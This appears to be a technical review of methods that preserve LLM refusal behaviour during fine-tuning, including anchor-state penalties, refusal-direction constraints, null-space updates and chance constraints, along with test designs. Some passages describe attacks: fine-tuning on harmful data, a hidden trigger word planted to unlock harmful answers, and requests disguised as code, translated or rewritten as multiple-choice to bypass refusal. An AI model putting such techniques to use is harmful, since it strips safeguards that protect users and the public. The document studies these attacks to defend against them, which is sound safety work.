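| Average | 70.7% | 5.7% | 78.1% | 78.2% |

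Accuracy fell slightly on the first three tasks. The average held steady because the AlpacaEval score rose by two points, or about two more wins on 105 test prompts. Lu and colleagues give no harmful score for the model before fine-tuning, so the remaining 5.7% could be damage the constraint failed to prevent or harmful answers the model would have given anyway.

The best of the other defences tested was a method from Qi, Panda and colleagues that keeps the probabilities of the first few response tokens near their original values. It left an average harmful score of 25.1% and reduced accuracy by two points. Three other defences left scores of 52% to 63%.

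SBR also worked with more harmful data and in other models. When the harmful share of the SST-2 training set ranged from 5% to 30%, the harmful score averaged 6.4% in Llama-3.1-8B, 6.1% in Qwen2.5-7B and 7.3% in Gemma-1.1-7B. Without SBR, the averages were 67% to 71%. The highest score with SBR was 10.3%, in Gemma with 30% harmful data. In a longer run of 50 passes over the data, the harmful score stayed low with SBR, whereas with other defences it exceeded 30% within 10 passes.

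### How many anchors, and which

A single anchor reduced the harmful score on SST-2 from 67.8% to about 6%. Lu and colleagues repeated the test three times for each number of anchors, drawing the anchors at random. They chose eight because accuracy was highest there and SBR added only 7% overhead to training. With 16 or more anchors, the overhead was 18% to 39%.

Three draws are enough to show that a single anchor can work, but too few to estimate how often one would fail. The anchors came from a pool of 24 prompts, mostly about weapons, drugs, fraud and other crimes. Some are doubtful choices, such as one asking how to put a horse out of its misery, which a safe model might well answer. The penalty preserves whatever the original model does with an anchor, so this one might preserve a helpful answer instead of a refusal.

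A simple filter avoids this. In *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026) stored a harmful prompt only if the original model refused it. A developer can also prefer anchors far from the boundary with compliance, since that distance determines how much spread and drift the guarantee can tolerate.

Random anchors may have worked partly because the test prompts came from the same collection as the harmful training examples. Requests disguised as code, or refused for reasons other than harm, can have quite different hidden states and may need their own anchors.

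Adding such anchors reduces the weight on each one, because SBR averages the penalty across anchors. With eight anchors and $\lambda = 50$, each has a weight of only 6.25. Similar anchors reinforce one another through the weights they share, but an unusual anchor gets little of this reinforcement. In Lu and colleagues' tests, a total weight of 5 was too weak to keep harmful answers rare. A developer who adds an anchor for an unusual kind of request may therefore need to raise $\lambda$ or give that anchor extra weight.

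### How heavy a penalty

On SST-2, the harmful score was 5.8% at $\lambda = 50$, 7.2% at 100 and 4.1% at 200. With 1,000 test prompts, sampling error is about 0.7 points for each score, so there is no clear trend. Accuracy fell from 94.6% with no penalty to 94.2% at $\lambda = 50$ and 92.9% at 200, a total drop of 15 of the 872 test sentences. Lu and colleagues conclude that any $\lambda$ from 10 to 100 works well.

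The benefit probably levels off because the penalty controls only the anchors. With one anchor, the pull back towards the stored state is $2\lambda$ times the drift. If the task pulls the anchor away with a roughly constant force, doubling $\lambda$ halves the drift. Once the drift is close to zero, raising $\lambda$ further can reduce it only slightly. Any remaining harmful answers come from prompts whose states moved even though the anchor did not, or from prompts that the original model already answered.

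The effect of a weight of 50 depends on whether the code sums or averages the squared differences over the state's coordinates, which the paper leaves unclear. The reported distances suggest that it averages them. Harmful prompts lay at an average squared distance of about 2.5 from an anchor. If that were a sum, a typical harmful prompt would be only about 1.6 from the anchor, less than three times the smallest distance (0.62) that Nikolaou and colleagues found among billions of pairs in this model. The figure of 2.5 is more likely an average over 4,096 coordinates, which would put the typical distance at about 100.

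Dividing an anchor's drift by its distance to a typical harmful prompt avoids the problem, provided that the penalty and the measured distances use the same convention. If the task loss falls by 1 during training, the penalty at $\lambda = 50$ can be at most 0.02. With a single anchor, the drift is then at most $\sqrt{0.02/2.5} \approx 9\%$ of that distance. With eight anchors, one could have drifted 25% if the other seven stayed still. A developer can track this ratio for each anchor during training, and it is easier to interpret than the raw penalty.

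### Which layer

Lu and colleagues also applied the penalty at earlier layers of Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers. The harmful score was 76.8% with the penalty at layer 2, 55.9% at layer 30 and 5.8% at layer 32. They conclude that when the penalty acts on an earlier layer, the later layers learn to produce the harmful answer anyway.

This is probably the main reason, but two other things could contribute. The penalty covers only the last prompt position, so after layer 30 attention can draw on vectors at earlier positions, which training can still change. The scale of the states also varies between layers, so the same $\lambda$ may constrain one layer more strongly than another. The final normalisation rescales the vector too, which could exaggerate the jump at layer 32 if the penalty there acts on the normalised vector. Tuning $\lambda$ separately for each layer would show how much of the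 difference comes from scale.

In another experiment, they penalised movement at all layers at once. The harmful score still rose from 12% to 59%, while the average movement of the states hardly changed. But the penalty's weight was 0.5, a hundredth of the value in SBR, so the result doesn't show that a strong penalty on all layers would fail. The final layer remains the best default because no trainable layer comes after it.

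### Testing the explanation

Lu and colleagues attribute the success of a single anchor to the geometry of the original model, where harmful prompts lay closer to the anchor than harmless ones did. This difference in distance shows that the two groups were separated, but not that their features had collapsed.

Even the separation may have little to do with harm. The harmless prompts were film-review sentences from SST-2, where the model's next token is a sentiment label, while the harmful prompts were mostly short questions, where the next token begins a refusal. The model uses final hidden states to predict the next token, so the two groups would probably be separated even in a model that couldn't recognise harm. A fairer test would use harmless questions of similar length and wording, including some about weapons or drugs.

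The penalty can interfere with any prompt, even a harmless one, whose gradients overlap with the anchor's. Lu and colleagues also argue that harmless prompts are safe because they lie outside the constraint's "effective radius", but the penalty has no such radius. Good accuracy on the four training tasks doesn't rule out interference elsewhere, since the task loss would have corrected it on those tasks. Harmless requests that resemble harmful ones are most at risk, and they did not test for over-refusal.

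Their work on hidden triggers is better evidence that prompts move together. They paired half of the harmful training prompts with refusals. They added a trigger word to the other half and paired those with harmful answers. The table shows the share of harmful answers on new prompts.

| Training | Without the trigger | With the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 3.2% | 65.7% |
| SBR | 1.8% | 4.7% |

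None of the anchors contained the trigger, so the model could in principle have satisfied both the data and the penalty by complying only when the trigger appeared. It learned to do this under ordinary fine-tuning but not with SBR, so constraining the model on prompts without the trigger also protected prompts with it. This is probably because learning the trigger shifts the states of all harmful prompts somewhat, even those the model still refuses, and SBR penalizes that shift.

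The anchors may not need to be harmful prompts. A heavy penalty on any prompts might slow learning enough to protect refusal, particularly with a small dataset and a low learning rate. Repeating the experiment with film-review sentences as anchors would test this. If the harmful score stayed near 70%, the protection would have to come from something that harmful prompts share. If it fell to 6%, where the anchors lie in hidden-state space would hardly matter.

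### The loss on the harmful examples

A tenth of the training examples teach the model to comply with harmful requests, while the anchor penalty holds in place the states that lead it to refuse similar ones. The loss on the harmful examples would show how training resolves this conflict, but Lu and colleagues don't report it.

The loss on the first token of each compliant answer is the most informative. If the original model gives that token a probability of 0.01, the loss is 4.6. If it stays that high throughout training, the anchors have kept the model from shifting towards compliance even on the prompts it was directly trained to comply with. This would be strong evidence that harmful prompts move together.

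If the loss instead falls to 0.1, the model has learned to comply with its training prompts while the anchors stayed in place, so the class has split. The model may still refuse new prompts, but only because they stayed on the same side as the anchors. Training on a larger or more varied set of harmful examples might then move more of these new prompts to the other side.

The loss on later tokens needs to be averaged separately from the loss on the first token. During training, the model is given the correct earlier tokens of each answer, so it can learn to continue a harmful answer without learning to start one. SBR doesn't constrain the states at those later positions. If the loss falls on later tokens but not on the first, the protection depends entirely on how the answer begins.

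The total loss would hide these differences. In a 100-token answer, a loss of 4.6 on the first token adds only 0.046 to the average, and nine-tenths of the training examples are harmless. Researchers who build the dataset know which examples are harmful, so they can record the separate losses with almost no extra work.

### Holding logits or supplying refusals

A developer can also store complete responses and either train the model to reproduce them or hold the logits at each of their tokens. Both are forms of replay. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado compared the two in Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B while fine-tuning the models on three harmless tasks in a row: completing code, summarising German news and answering science questions.

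For each task, they mixed 500 stored prompts into 5,000 task examples. Of the stored prompts, 350 were harmful and came with refusals, while 150 were harmless but looked suspicious and came with helpful answers. One version of the training taught the model these responses, another penalised squared differences between its logits and the original model's at every response token, and a third did both. The table gives averages over three orderings of the tasks. The last column compares the direction that separates harmful from harmless prompts at a middle layer with the same direction in the original model.

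| Model and method | Attack success | Over-refusal, XSTest | Over-refusal, OR-Bench | Cosine with original refusal direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, original | 52.1% | 4.8% | 13.0% | 1.00 |
| Mistral, task data only | 69.6% | 2.8% | 3.9% | 0.74 |
| Mistral, supplied responses | 1.0% | 28.0% | 66.4% | 0.72 |
| Mistral, matched logits | 46.7% | 7.9% | 18.1% | 0.98 |
| Mistral, both | 7.1% | 17.3% | 60.5% | 0.96 |
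| Llama, original | 5.8% | 4.8% | 72.4% | 1.00 |
| Llama, task data only | 38.3% | 3.5% | 11.1% | 0.89 |
| Llama, supplied responses | 1.2% | 24.9% | 77.2% | 0.83 |
| Llama, matched logits | 4.9% | 4.5% | 74.9% | 1.00 |
| Llama, both | 1.4% | 10.5% | 72.3% | 0.99 |

Supplied responses nearly eliminated harmful answers in both models, but Mistral then refused two-thirds of the harmless OR-Bench requests. Matching logits kept each model close to its original behaviour, including its faults. Mistral still answered almost half of the harmful requests, and Llama still refused three-quarters of the harmless ones in OR-Bench. A readout constraint has the same limitation because it also copies the original model.

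Task scores gave no warning of over-refusal. Mistral's average score for completing code stayed between 53.2 and 54.1 with every method.

The mix of stored prompts affected the results, however. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado repeated the combined method on Mistral in two orderings, using equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts. In one ordering, OR-Bench over-refusal fell from 58.8% to 48.0% while attack success rose from 8.3% to 13.8%. In the other, over-refusal fell from 64.6% to 50.0% while attack success rose from 6.7% to 7.9%. SBR could use a similar mix, since it needs only a stored state for each anchor. Adding harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, and that the original model answers, would preserve those answers too.

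Task order also mattered. Without protection, the success rate of attacks on Llama rose to 10.4% when training on science questions came first, but averaged 47.7% when it came last. Developers who fine-tune a model several times should keep using the original model's states or logits, as Ruellan and Benavides-Prado did, because recording new ones before each stage would let small changes accumulate.

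Supplied responses are the best choice when the original model is not safe enough, as long as the developer also measures over-refusal. Matched logits suit a model that already behaves well. They are especially useful when the whole response matters, because they cover later tokens that SBR does not constrain. SBR needs far fewer prompts and no written responses. But these results don't show which method would best withstand harmful data, because all three tasks were harmless.

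### Holding the refusal direction

Constraining the whole hidden state may block useful changes along with harmful ones. In *Anchoring Refusal Direction*, Du, Fan and colleagues (2025) instead constrain only the state's projection onto the refusal direction, which is one number per layer. They found that this direction rotates during ordinary fine-tuning, most sharply in the first pass over the data. Their method, ProCon, penalises changes in the projection at every layer and response token. It uses no anchors because it applies the penalty to the fine-tuning examples themselves.

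A strong penalty throughout training hurt task performance, so Du and colleagues also tried a warm-up version that applies a strong penalty only in the early passes. Harmless training data lie mostly on one side of the refusal direction, so they also tested adding 1,000 safety examples. They fine-tuned three chat models on 6,659 reasoning examples and 10,000 general instructions. The table shows average attack success on six sets of harmful prompts, four of which disguised the requests.

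| Training | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 6.1% | 5.7% | 18.9% |
| No penalty | 61.2% | 71.3% | 69.1% |
| Mild penalty throughout | 28.8% | 62.7% | 36.3% |
| Strong penalty during warm-up | 20.5% | 37.9% | 33.5% |
| Warm-up penalty and safety examples | 12.9% | 9.2% | 17.6% |

Task accuracy was about the same in all the fine-tuned versions. On Llama-2, the safety examples alone left attack success at 35.3%, so the penalty clearly contributed to the combined result. There is no such comparison for Llama-3, where the combination helped most, so the examples may account for much of the improvement there. When the Llama-2 training data also included 100 compliant answers to harmful requests, attack success was 39.8% with the warm-up penalty alone and 15.2% with the penalty and safety examples together.

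These percentages aren't comparable with SBR's harmful scores, because Du and colleagues counted an attack as successful whenever the answer contained none of a list of refusal phrases. They also argue that the sentiment and topic classification tasks used in earlier tests are too easy, and that many defences that do well on them fail on reasoning and conversation. SBR did just as well on maths and general instructions as on classification, which partly answers this criticism. But its training was much gentler than that of Du and colleagues, who used a learning rate 20 times as high and about 17 times as many examples.

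The refusal direction is a poor measure of safety. In Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's experiment on Mistral, the direction turned about as far with supplied responses as with task data alone, yet attack success was 1.0% with supplied responses and 69.6% with task data alone. They also found that removing each fine-tuned Llama model's own refusal direction eliminated 71% of refusals after training with matched logits but only 6% after training on supplied responses. The Llama model trained on supplied responses seems to refuse in a way that the direction at that layer doesn't capture.

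This is consistent with ProCon's results. Holding the direction may help preserve an existing way of refusing, but a model can also learn another way to refuse. So developers who use ProCon should judge it by the model's responses, not by how little the direction turns.

In *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe (2026) found that safe and unsafe prompts activated overlapping representations in five models from the Llama and Qwen families, and that the subspaces that strengthened safe behaviour also strengthened useful behaviour. If these results hold, no small set of directions is specific to safety. That also weakens Lu and colleagues' argument that SBR causes little interference because refusal and ordinary reasoning use largely perpendicular directions.

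ProCon is most useful for harmless fine-tuning when a whole-state penalty reduces accuracy too much. It is less suitable when harmful data are likely, because its penalty stops after the warm-up and nothing then limits further movement.

### Keeping layer outputs exactly

A penalty allows some drift if that drift reduces the task loss enough. Null-space methods aim to prevent drift entirely. They store a set of prompts and allow only weight changes that produce zero when applied to the inputs each linear layer receives for those prompts.

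If the first layer's update gives zero on its stored inputs, its output for those prompts doesn't change. The next layer then receives the same inputs as before, so its update also gives zero, and so on through the network. As long as all the other weights stay frozen, the final hidden state is unchanged at every position of every stored prompt. SBR would need an infinite $\lambda$ to achieve this, and would do so only at the last position.

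GuardSpace, introduced in *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025), applies this to refusal, normally with 520 stored prompts. It also initializes the LoRA matrices from the parts of the original weights that matter least for harmful prompts. In the main GSM8K test, a tenth of the training data was harmful. The table shows results for Llama-2-7B-Chat, whose harmful score was 2.4% before fine-tuning.

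| Method | Harmful score | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LoRA | 56.0% | 23.8% |
| Special starting point only | 52.0% | 28.6% |
| Null-space restriction only | 5.2% | 26.2% |
| Both (GuardSpace) | 3.6% | 28.0% |

Almost all the protection comes from the null-space restriction, but it needed many more prompts than SBR. The harmful score was 24.8% with 120 stored prompts and fell to 4–6% only with more than about 220.

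That is surprising, because holding every layer and position on 120 prompts should constrain the weights far more than holding one final hidden state. The models and training recipes differed, so the comparison isn't clean, but it is another reason to suspect that SBR's single anchor benefited from gentle training. Running both methods on the same model with the same data would help settle the question.

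In practice, the protection is rarely exact. A few hundred prompts can contain more tokens than a layer has input dimensions, which may leave no direction completely unused. Fang and colleagues therefore protect only the directions that carry 99% of the stored inputs' squared length. The part of an input that lies in the other directions, where the weights can change, is on average about $\sqrt{0.01} = 10\%$ as long as the input itself.

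Fang and colleagues' results suggest that this looseness does little harm. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B separately on nine tasks and then tested its mathematical reasoning. Average accuracy fell from 63.8% to 13.9% with ordinary LoRA but only to 63.2% with the null-space version, and the two methods did equally well on the new tasks. Accuracy on reasoning held at any threshold from 80% to 99% but dropped sharply at 75%. It was stable with 64 or more stored examples, but 32 were too few. They did not test refusal, so a developer would need to find the right number of prompts for that separately.

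The model could also still learn the new tasks under the restriction, provided that training could change the feed-forward layers. Adapting only the query, key and value matrices in the attention layers made performance on those tasks noticeably worse.

Projecting the weight changes after training appears less reliable. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado tested SafeLoRA, which projects finished LoRA updates using the difference between a model's weights before and after alignment. At its main setting, SafeLoRA cut the attack success rate on Llama from 38.3% to 20.3% but raised over-refusal on OR-Bench from 11.1% to 43.7%. Part of that increase only brought over-refusal back to the original model's level. On Mistral, the same setting left the attack success rate slightly higher than with no protection.

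A null-space method makes most sense when a developer can collect several hundred representative prompts and expects harmful data, because fine-tuning cannot override the restriction on the stored inputs. SBR is easier to try first, since it needs only a few prompts and one extra term in the loss. If the anchors stay still but other harmful prompts drift, a larger $\lambda$ won't help, and the developer needs more varied anchors or a method that also restricts the earlier layers.

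## Testing whether the behaviour held

After training with a readout constraint, a developer can check the anchor prompts in seconds, but the model's behaviour is least likely to have changed on those prompts. The other tests in the table cover more than the anchors. The last column shows which tests Lu and colleagues reported for Safety Bottleneck Regularization (SBR).

| Test | Sign of failure | Reported for SBR? |
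|---|---|---|
| Compare the readout and final normalisation weights before and after | Any difference | No |
| Divide each anchor's drift by its distance to the nearest boundary | A ratio near 1 for any anchor | No |
| Measure how far other harmful prompts lie from the anchor's old state, before and after | Prompts move beyond the anchor's distance to the boundary | Average distance before, only a plot after |
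| Compute the refusal margin of each prompt | Low or negative margins, especially within one group | No |
| Judge complete answers | A refusal that turns into a harmful answer | Yes, on 1,000 new prompts |
| Repeat with other topics, languages and templates | One group does much worse than the rest | No, apart from a trigger word |
| Test harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones | More refusals than in the original model | No |
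| Test the new task and general writing | Low accuracy or incoherent text | Task accuracy only |
| Continue training well past the planned end | Margins fall or harmful answers become more common | Harmful score over 50 passes |

Lu and colleagues describe the 100 harmful prompts in the spread measurement as unseen, but their appendix indicates that these prompts came from the attack data. If so, the plot shows that prompts the model was trained to answer still lay near the anchor after that training. That would be encouraging, but the spread of entirely new prompts would still be unmeasured.

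Each test needs the original model's result on the same prompt, because an overall harmfulness score doesn't separate lost refusals from faults the constraint preserved. A refusal is lost if the original model refused the prompt and the new model answers it, while a fault is preserved if both models answer.

### An example of a hidden failure

The numbers in this example are invented. A developer uses one anchor with a refusal margin of 8. As in the earlier examples, $\|w_r - w_c\| = 1.41$, so the anchor starts 5.7 from the boundary. Training moves it by 0.05, less than 1% of that distance.

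The developer then tests the fine-tuned model on 200 harmful prompts, all of which the original model refused. For simplicity, every prompt in a group has the same values, and the first token determines the answer.

| Group | Prompts | Distance from anchor's old state | Margin | Refused after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plainly worded | 180 | 3.0 → 3.2 | 7.5 → 7.0 | 180 |
| Translated | 10 | 5.0 → 6.5 | 5.0 → 3.0 | 10 |
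| Disguised as code | 10 | 6.5 → 9.0 | 3.0 → −1.0 | 0 |

The average margin falls only from 7.15 to 6.4, and the attack success rate is 5%, about the same as SBR's published harmful score. But the model now answers every request disguised as code.

The results were partly predictable from the distances. The disguised prompts started more than 5.7 from the anchor, so the spread guarantee never covered them. The translated prompts lost that guarantee during training but kept a positive margin.

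### Averages and subgroups

Entesari and Fazlyab (2026) prove in *Beyond Average Safety* that limiting average damage can still leave many prompts badly damaged. If the average may be as high as $\mu$, any share of prompts smaller than $\mu/\tau$ can suffer damage greater than $\tau$. The average loss of margin in the example is 0.75, which would allow almost a quarter of the prompts to lose more than 3.

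They propose limiting the share of failures directly, with what they call a chance constraint. For each prompt in a safety dataset, let $\Delta$ be the fall in the log-probability of a stored safe response since the start of fine-tuning. The constraint allows $\Delta$ to exceed $\tau$ on at most a share $\alpha$ of the prompts. In their main experiments, $\tau = 0.1$ and $\alpha = 0.05$.

A count of failures gives training no useful gradient, because it stays constant until a prompt crosses the threshold. They therefore replace each count with a ramp that is never smaller:

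$$\max\big(1 + \beta(\Delta - \tau),\, 0\big).$$

At each step, the method keeps the fine-tuning update if it satisfies the constraint and otherwise makes the smallest correction needed to satisfy it. In practice, the guarantee is only approximate because each step estimates the constraint from a small batch.

With their $\beta$ of 10, the ramp simplifies to $10\Delta$ whenever $\Delta$ is positive. The constraint then requires the average of $\Delta$ across prompts to be at most 0.005, with negative values counted as zero so that gains on some prompts can't cancel losses on others. This still limits only an average, but it is very strict, since no more than 5% of prompts can lose more than 0.1.

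Entesari and Fazlyab tested the method on training data that were half harmful. With film-review classification as the ordinary task, Qwen-3.5-4B had a harmful score of 35.0% before fine-tuning, 54.6% after ordinary fine-tuning and 34.0% after fine-tuning with the constraint. Llama-3.1-8B was already unsafe before fine-tuning, with a score of 78.6%, and the constraint kept it close to that level, at 77.6%.

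High percentiles of the harm scores can reveal changes that don't show up in the overall rate. In Qwen-3.5-9B, the share of harmful answers barely changed, but the 90th percentile of the judge's harm probability rose from 0.78 to 0.84. The rise is only slightly larger than the variation between training runs, so it may be due to chance. Percentiles don't show which prompts drew more harmful answers, so a developer still needs to compare results prompt by prompt.

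A chance constraint can also miss large losses in a subgroup. In the invented example, the prompts disguised as code make up 5% of the test set. A rule that lets 5% of prompts lose more than 3 would be met even if every prompt in that group did. The limit therefore has to apply to each group separately.

Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Geometry Collapses*, report a possible case of this kind. They studied guard models, which screen prompts for other AI systems. Fine-tuning one of them, WildGuard, on 2,000 ordinary Alpaca examples raised its attack success rate from 9.2% to 17.1%. Adding a penalty on movement along safety-related directions at several layers lowered the rate to 3.6%. But with the penalty, the rate on prompts about physical harm was 10%, whereas it was zero before fine-tuning and after fine-tuning without the penalty.

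They attribute the increase in harmful answers about physical harm to a shortage of such prompts among those the penalty used. That is plausible, but the percentages in their results suggest that this category had only ten test prompts, so the whole increase may come from a single answer. Testing so few prompts can also miss failures. Zero harmful answers to ten prompts is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate as high as 26%. To rule out a rate above 5% at the same confidence, a developer needs at least 59 prompts in the group with no harmful answers.

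### Complete answers and unfamiliar prompts

A positive margin at the first token doesn't guarantee a safe answer. In *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the coding model Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct on 300 harmful cybersecurity examples. They then gave it 110 harmful requests and grouped the requests by the initial probability of a refusal.

| Initial refusal probability | Requests | Began with a refusal, then gave harmful content |
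|---|---|---|
| 0.3–0.6 | 10 | 9 |
| 0.6–0.9 | 68 | 52 |
| 0.9–1.0 | 32 | 22 |

A test of first tokens alone would have passed nearly all of the last group, although more than two-thirds of its answers became harmful. The model that gave these answers had no readout constraint. SBR's low harmful scores were measured on complete answers, so in those experiments protecting the opening seems to have protected most of what followed. A developer using different training data would need to check this again.

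Tian and colleagues' own defence, SafeHold, constrains the first-token probabilities on eight harmful prompts and also trains the model to produce complete refusals. The combination worked better than either part alone in all 15 pairings of model and benchmark, which suggests that constraining the first token alone leaves some later failures uncorrected. The survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise concludes that constraining the first few tokens isn't enough when the training data are harmful.

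Linear probes can't replace these behavioural tests, because they can still detect harmfulness in a model that now refuses less often. In three models that Tian and colleagues fine-tuned on harmful examples, probes for harmfulness still scored above 0.97, but the models gave harmful answers to 97–98% of the requests in a cybersecurity test.

A developer's test prompts also need to cover topics absent from the customer's fine-tuning data. Tian and colleagues trained the coding model on three harmful datasets, two about code and one about general topics. The general dataset produced the highest attack success rates on all three tests of harmful coding requests, between 92% and 98%.

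The developer also needs to test other languages and templates in the same way. For languages, the developer can translate a fixed set of requests and check which translations the original model refuses, since a translation it already answered can't show whether the constraint worked. For templates, the developer can change the system prompt and put harmful requests into the format of the new task. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026) recommends this second test for models trained on narrow formats, and cites evidence that rewriting harmful requests as multiple-choice questions can bypass refusal.

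### Over-refusal and lost ability

Harmless prompts that share words or topics with the anchors are the most likely to reveal new over-refusal. If an anchor asks how to make a bomb, the test set should include questions about bath bombs and bomb disposal. Standard sets such as XSTest and OR-Bench provide broader coverage. SafeHold's average over-refusal rate on XSTest was only 2.7%, but one benchmark isn't enough. In Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's experiment, Mistral trained on supplied responses over-refused more than twice as often on OR-Bench as on XSTest.

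A model can also avoid harmful answers because it no longer produces useful text. Hossain and colleagues' most dramatic result may be an example. The guard model Granite Guardian refused 85% of 20 harmful prompts before fine-tuning and none after fine-tuning on the same harmless Alpaca examples. But the fine-tuned model also complied with none, because all of its answers were incoherent, so it would have scored perfectly on a test that counted only harmful answers.

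In Granite Guardian's last layer, the distance between the average states for harmful and harmless prompts fell from 12.19 to 0.00. The similarity between the old and new states was also exactly zero, as was the class separation relative to spread. Hossain and colleagues interpret the fall in distance as a sign that the model's safety geometry was destroyed. However, state vectors of all zeros would produce all three values, so a numerical fault during training could explain the result. Testing the model on ordinary prompts would help identify such a fault.

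The results for the other guard models were less extreme, but the refusal test suits them poorly. It was based on refusal phrases, and guard models are mainly designed to classify prompts. By this test, LlamaGuard refused only 5% of harmful prompts before fine-tuning and 15% afterwards.

WildGuard's refusals fell from 35% to 5% (seven prompts to one). Its Fisher score, the distance between the two class means divided by the sum of their spreads, rose slightly from 0.97 to 1.01. The distance itself fell by 28%, from 11.03 to 7.94, so the combined spread must have fallen by about 31%. Hossain and colleagues recommend the Fisher score as a safety indicator, but monitoring it here would not have revealed the drop in refusals.

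Incoherent answers can also make a model look less safe than it is. Vishnubhotla and colleagues fine-tuned four chat models on several harmless tasks, two of which required one-letter or one-word answers. Some models then gave equally short answers to questions from safety benchmarks. An automated judge, LlamaGuard, labelled many of these meaningless answers unsafe.

They recommend reporting perplexity, a measure of how unlikely the generated text is under another language model, alongside safety scores. High perplexity suggests incoherent text, though it is still worth reading a sample of the answers. They also found that models often complied with a request without giving an answer that the judge rated harmful, so refusal and harmfulness need separate measurements.

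The conclusions also depended on the benchmark. After training on maths problems, Llama-3.1-8B gave fewer harmful answers than the original model on SORRY-Bench but more on a set of clearly harmful prompts from BeaverTails. Developers should therefore choose their benchmarks before seeing the results, and report the results from all of them.

This matters for SBR because two of its four tasks require short labels, and Lu and colleagues didn't report perplexity. But SBR did just as well on the other two tasks, so incoherent answers are unlikely to explain the overall result.

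A safety score also means little if the model hasn't learned its new task. In Entesari and Fazlyab's maths experiment with Qwen-3.5-4B, SafeLoRA kept the harmful score at 35.8%, but accuracy was only 13.5%, compared with 63.3% after ordinary fine-tuning. Their method had almost the same harmful score, 36.0%, but reached 26.7% accuracy. A fair comparison should include both figures, preferably after tuning each method to the same task accuracy.

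### Longer training

*A Few Steps Further* (2026) examines fifteen defences against malicious fine-tuning and why they weaken as training continues. This weakening may not show up in an intermediate measurement such as weight distance. Lu and colleagues trained a model on harmful examples while penalising the distance of its weights from their starting values. Between steps 60 and 600, the harmful score rose from 8% to 73%, while that distance fell only from 0.90 to 0.88.

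Springer and colleagues propose a law for how fast alignment deteriorates. They define the loss of a skill, such as refusal, as the fall in the average log-probability of its ideal responses. Their main proof assumes that the starting model already gives those responses exactly the right probabilities, though a weaker assumption is enough. It then uses three conditions:

1. The skill is sensitive mainly to movement in a few directions of weight space.
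2. The first fine-tuning gradient has almost no component in those directions.
3. As the weights move, the curvature of the fine-tuning loss turns the gradient towards them.

After training for a short time $t$, the weights have moved by approximately

$$-t\,g + \frac{t^2}{2}\,(\nabla g)\,g,$$

where $g$ is the initial gradient and $\nabla g$ describes how it changes as the weights move. By the second condition, the first term contributes almost nothing in the sensitive directions, so movement there grows as $t^2$. The loss of the skill grows as the square of that movement, or $t^4$. Under this law, training for twice as long would do 16 times as much damage.

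However, the proof has a gap. Its lower bound has the form $at^4 - bt^3$, where the second term accounts for the approximation error. When $t$ is small, the second term is larger, so the bound is negative and uninformative. The bound becomes positive only when $t$ exceeds $b/a$, where the approximation may no longer hold. The proof therefore doesn't establish the fourth-power law, though the law could still be correct.

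The experiments don't test the law either, because they compare datasets after training instead of tracking damage over time. They also don't show that damage is inevitable. After LoRA training on dialogue summaries or maths problems, Llama-3.2-3B scored 1.10 on a harmfulness scale from 1 to 5, compared with 1.11 before. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that harmfulness generally rose in the first two passes over harmless data and then fell. This doesn't refute Springer and colleagues' law, which covers only early training, but it shows that extrapolating from a few early checkpoints is risky.

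Springer and colleagues argue that protecting a fixed set of directions fails because curvature eventually bends training back into the sensitive ones, unless the protection is continually updated. SBR recalculates its penalty at every step, so it can respond to an anchor's drift whatever caused it. Suppose curvature pushes the anchor at a rate $\gamma t$, which grows with time, while the penalty pulls it back at $\kappa$ times its drift $s$:

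$$\frac{ds}{dt} = \gamma t - \kappa s.$$

Without the penalty, the drift is $s = \gamma t^2/2$. With it, the drift is eventually close to $\gamma t/\kappa$. For $\gamma = 0.01$, $\kappa = 1$ and $t = 100$, the penalty reduces the drift from 50 to about 1. The anchor therefore no longer follows the fourth-power law. Other prompts depart from it only to the extent that their gradients overlap with the anchor's, because the penalty doesn't measure their drift.

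The null-space restriction in GuardSpace also avoids this problem for its stored prompts. Although its directions are fixed, it keeps the layer outputs for those prompts exactly the same however far the weights move. It does not guarantee this for other prompts.

A test of longer training should therefore track prompts that the constraint doesn't cover. The developer can train for several times the planned number of updates, save checkpoints and plot the lowest margins in each group. To test the fourth-power law, researchers can plot the drop in log-probability against training time on log-log axes. The law predicts a straight line with a slope of 4 early in training.

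### Testing the collapse explanation

Passing all these tests doesn't show why a constraint worked. A tight refusal class, shared gradients and slower learning could each explain SBR's results. To tell these explanations apart, researchers could predict which prompts will flip, then vary the tightness of the class and the choice of anchors.

**Predicting individual prompts.** Before the constrained run, researchers would record each harmful prompt's margin $m_0(x)$, its distance from the anchor and the overlap between its gradients and the anchor's. They would also fine-tune a copy without the penalty and record how much margin each prompt lost, $P(x)$. If the penalty restores the margin of a single anchor $a$ completely, the kernel approximation predicts

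$$m(x) \approx m_0(x) - P(x) + \frac{K(x,a)}{K(a,a)}\,P(a).$$

$K$ is the tangent kernel for the margin alone, so it is a single number for each pair of prompts. Suppose a prompt starts with a margin of 3, and without the penalty its margin would fall by 5 and the anchor's by 4. If the kernel ratio is 0.25, the penalty restores only 0.25 × 4 = 1, and the prompt's margin ends at −1. With a ratio of 0.9, it would end at 1.6 and the model would still refuse.

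The starting margin is the baseline predictor, because prompts near the boundary will flip more easily whichever explanation is right. Researchers can then test whether adding distance or gradient overlap improves predictions on topics they didn't use to fit the predictor. If only overlap improves them, shared gradients matter more than tightness.

With LoRA, $B$ starts at zero, so the gradient with respect to $A$ is also zero and the initial kernel omits half of the trainable matrices. Measuring overlap again after a short warm-up would be sensible. Springer and colleagues' results are another reason for caution with LoRA. Their score for the overlap between weight changes and safety-sensitive directions mostly distinguished dangerous datasets from safe ones after full fine-tuning, but not after LoRA.

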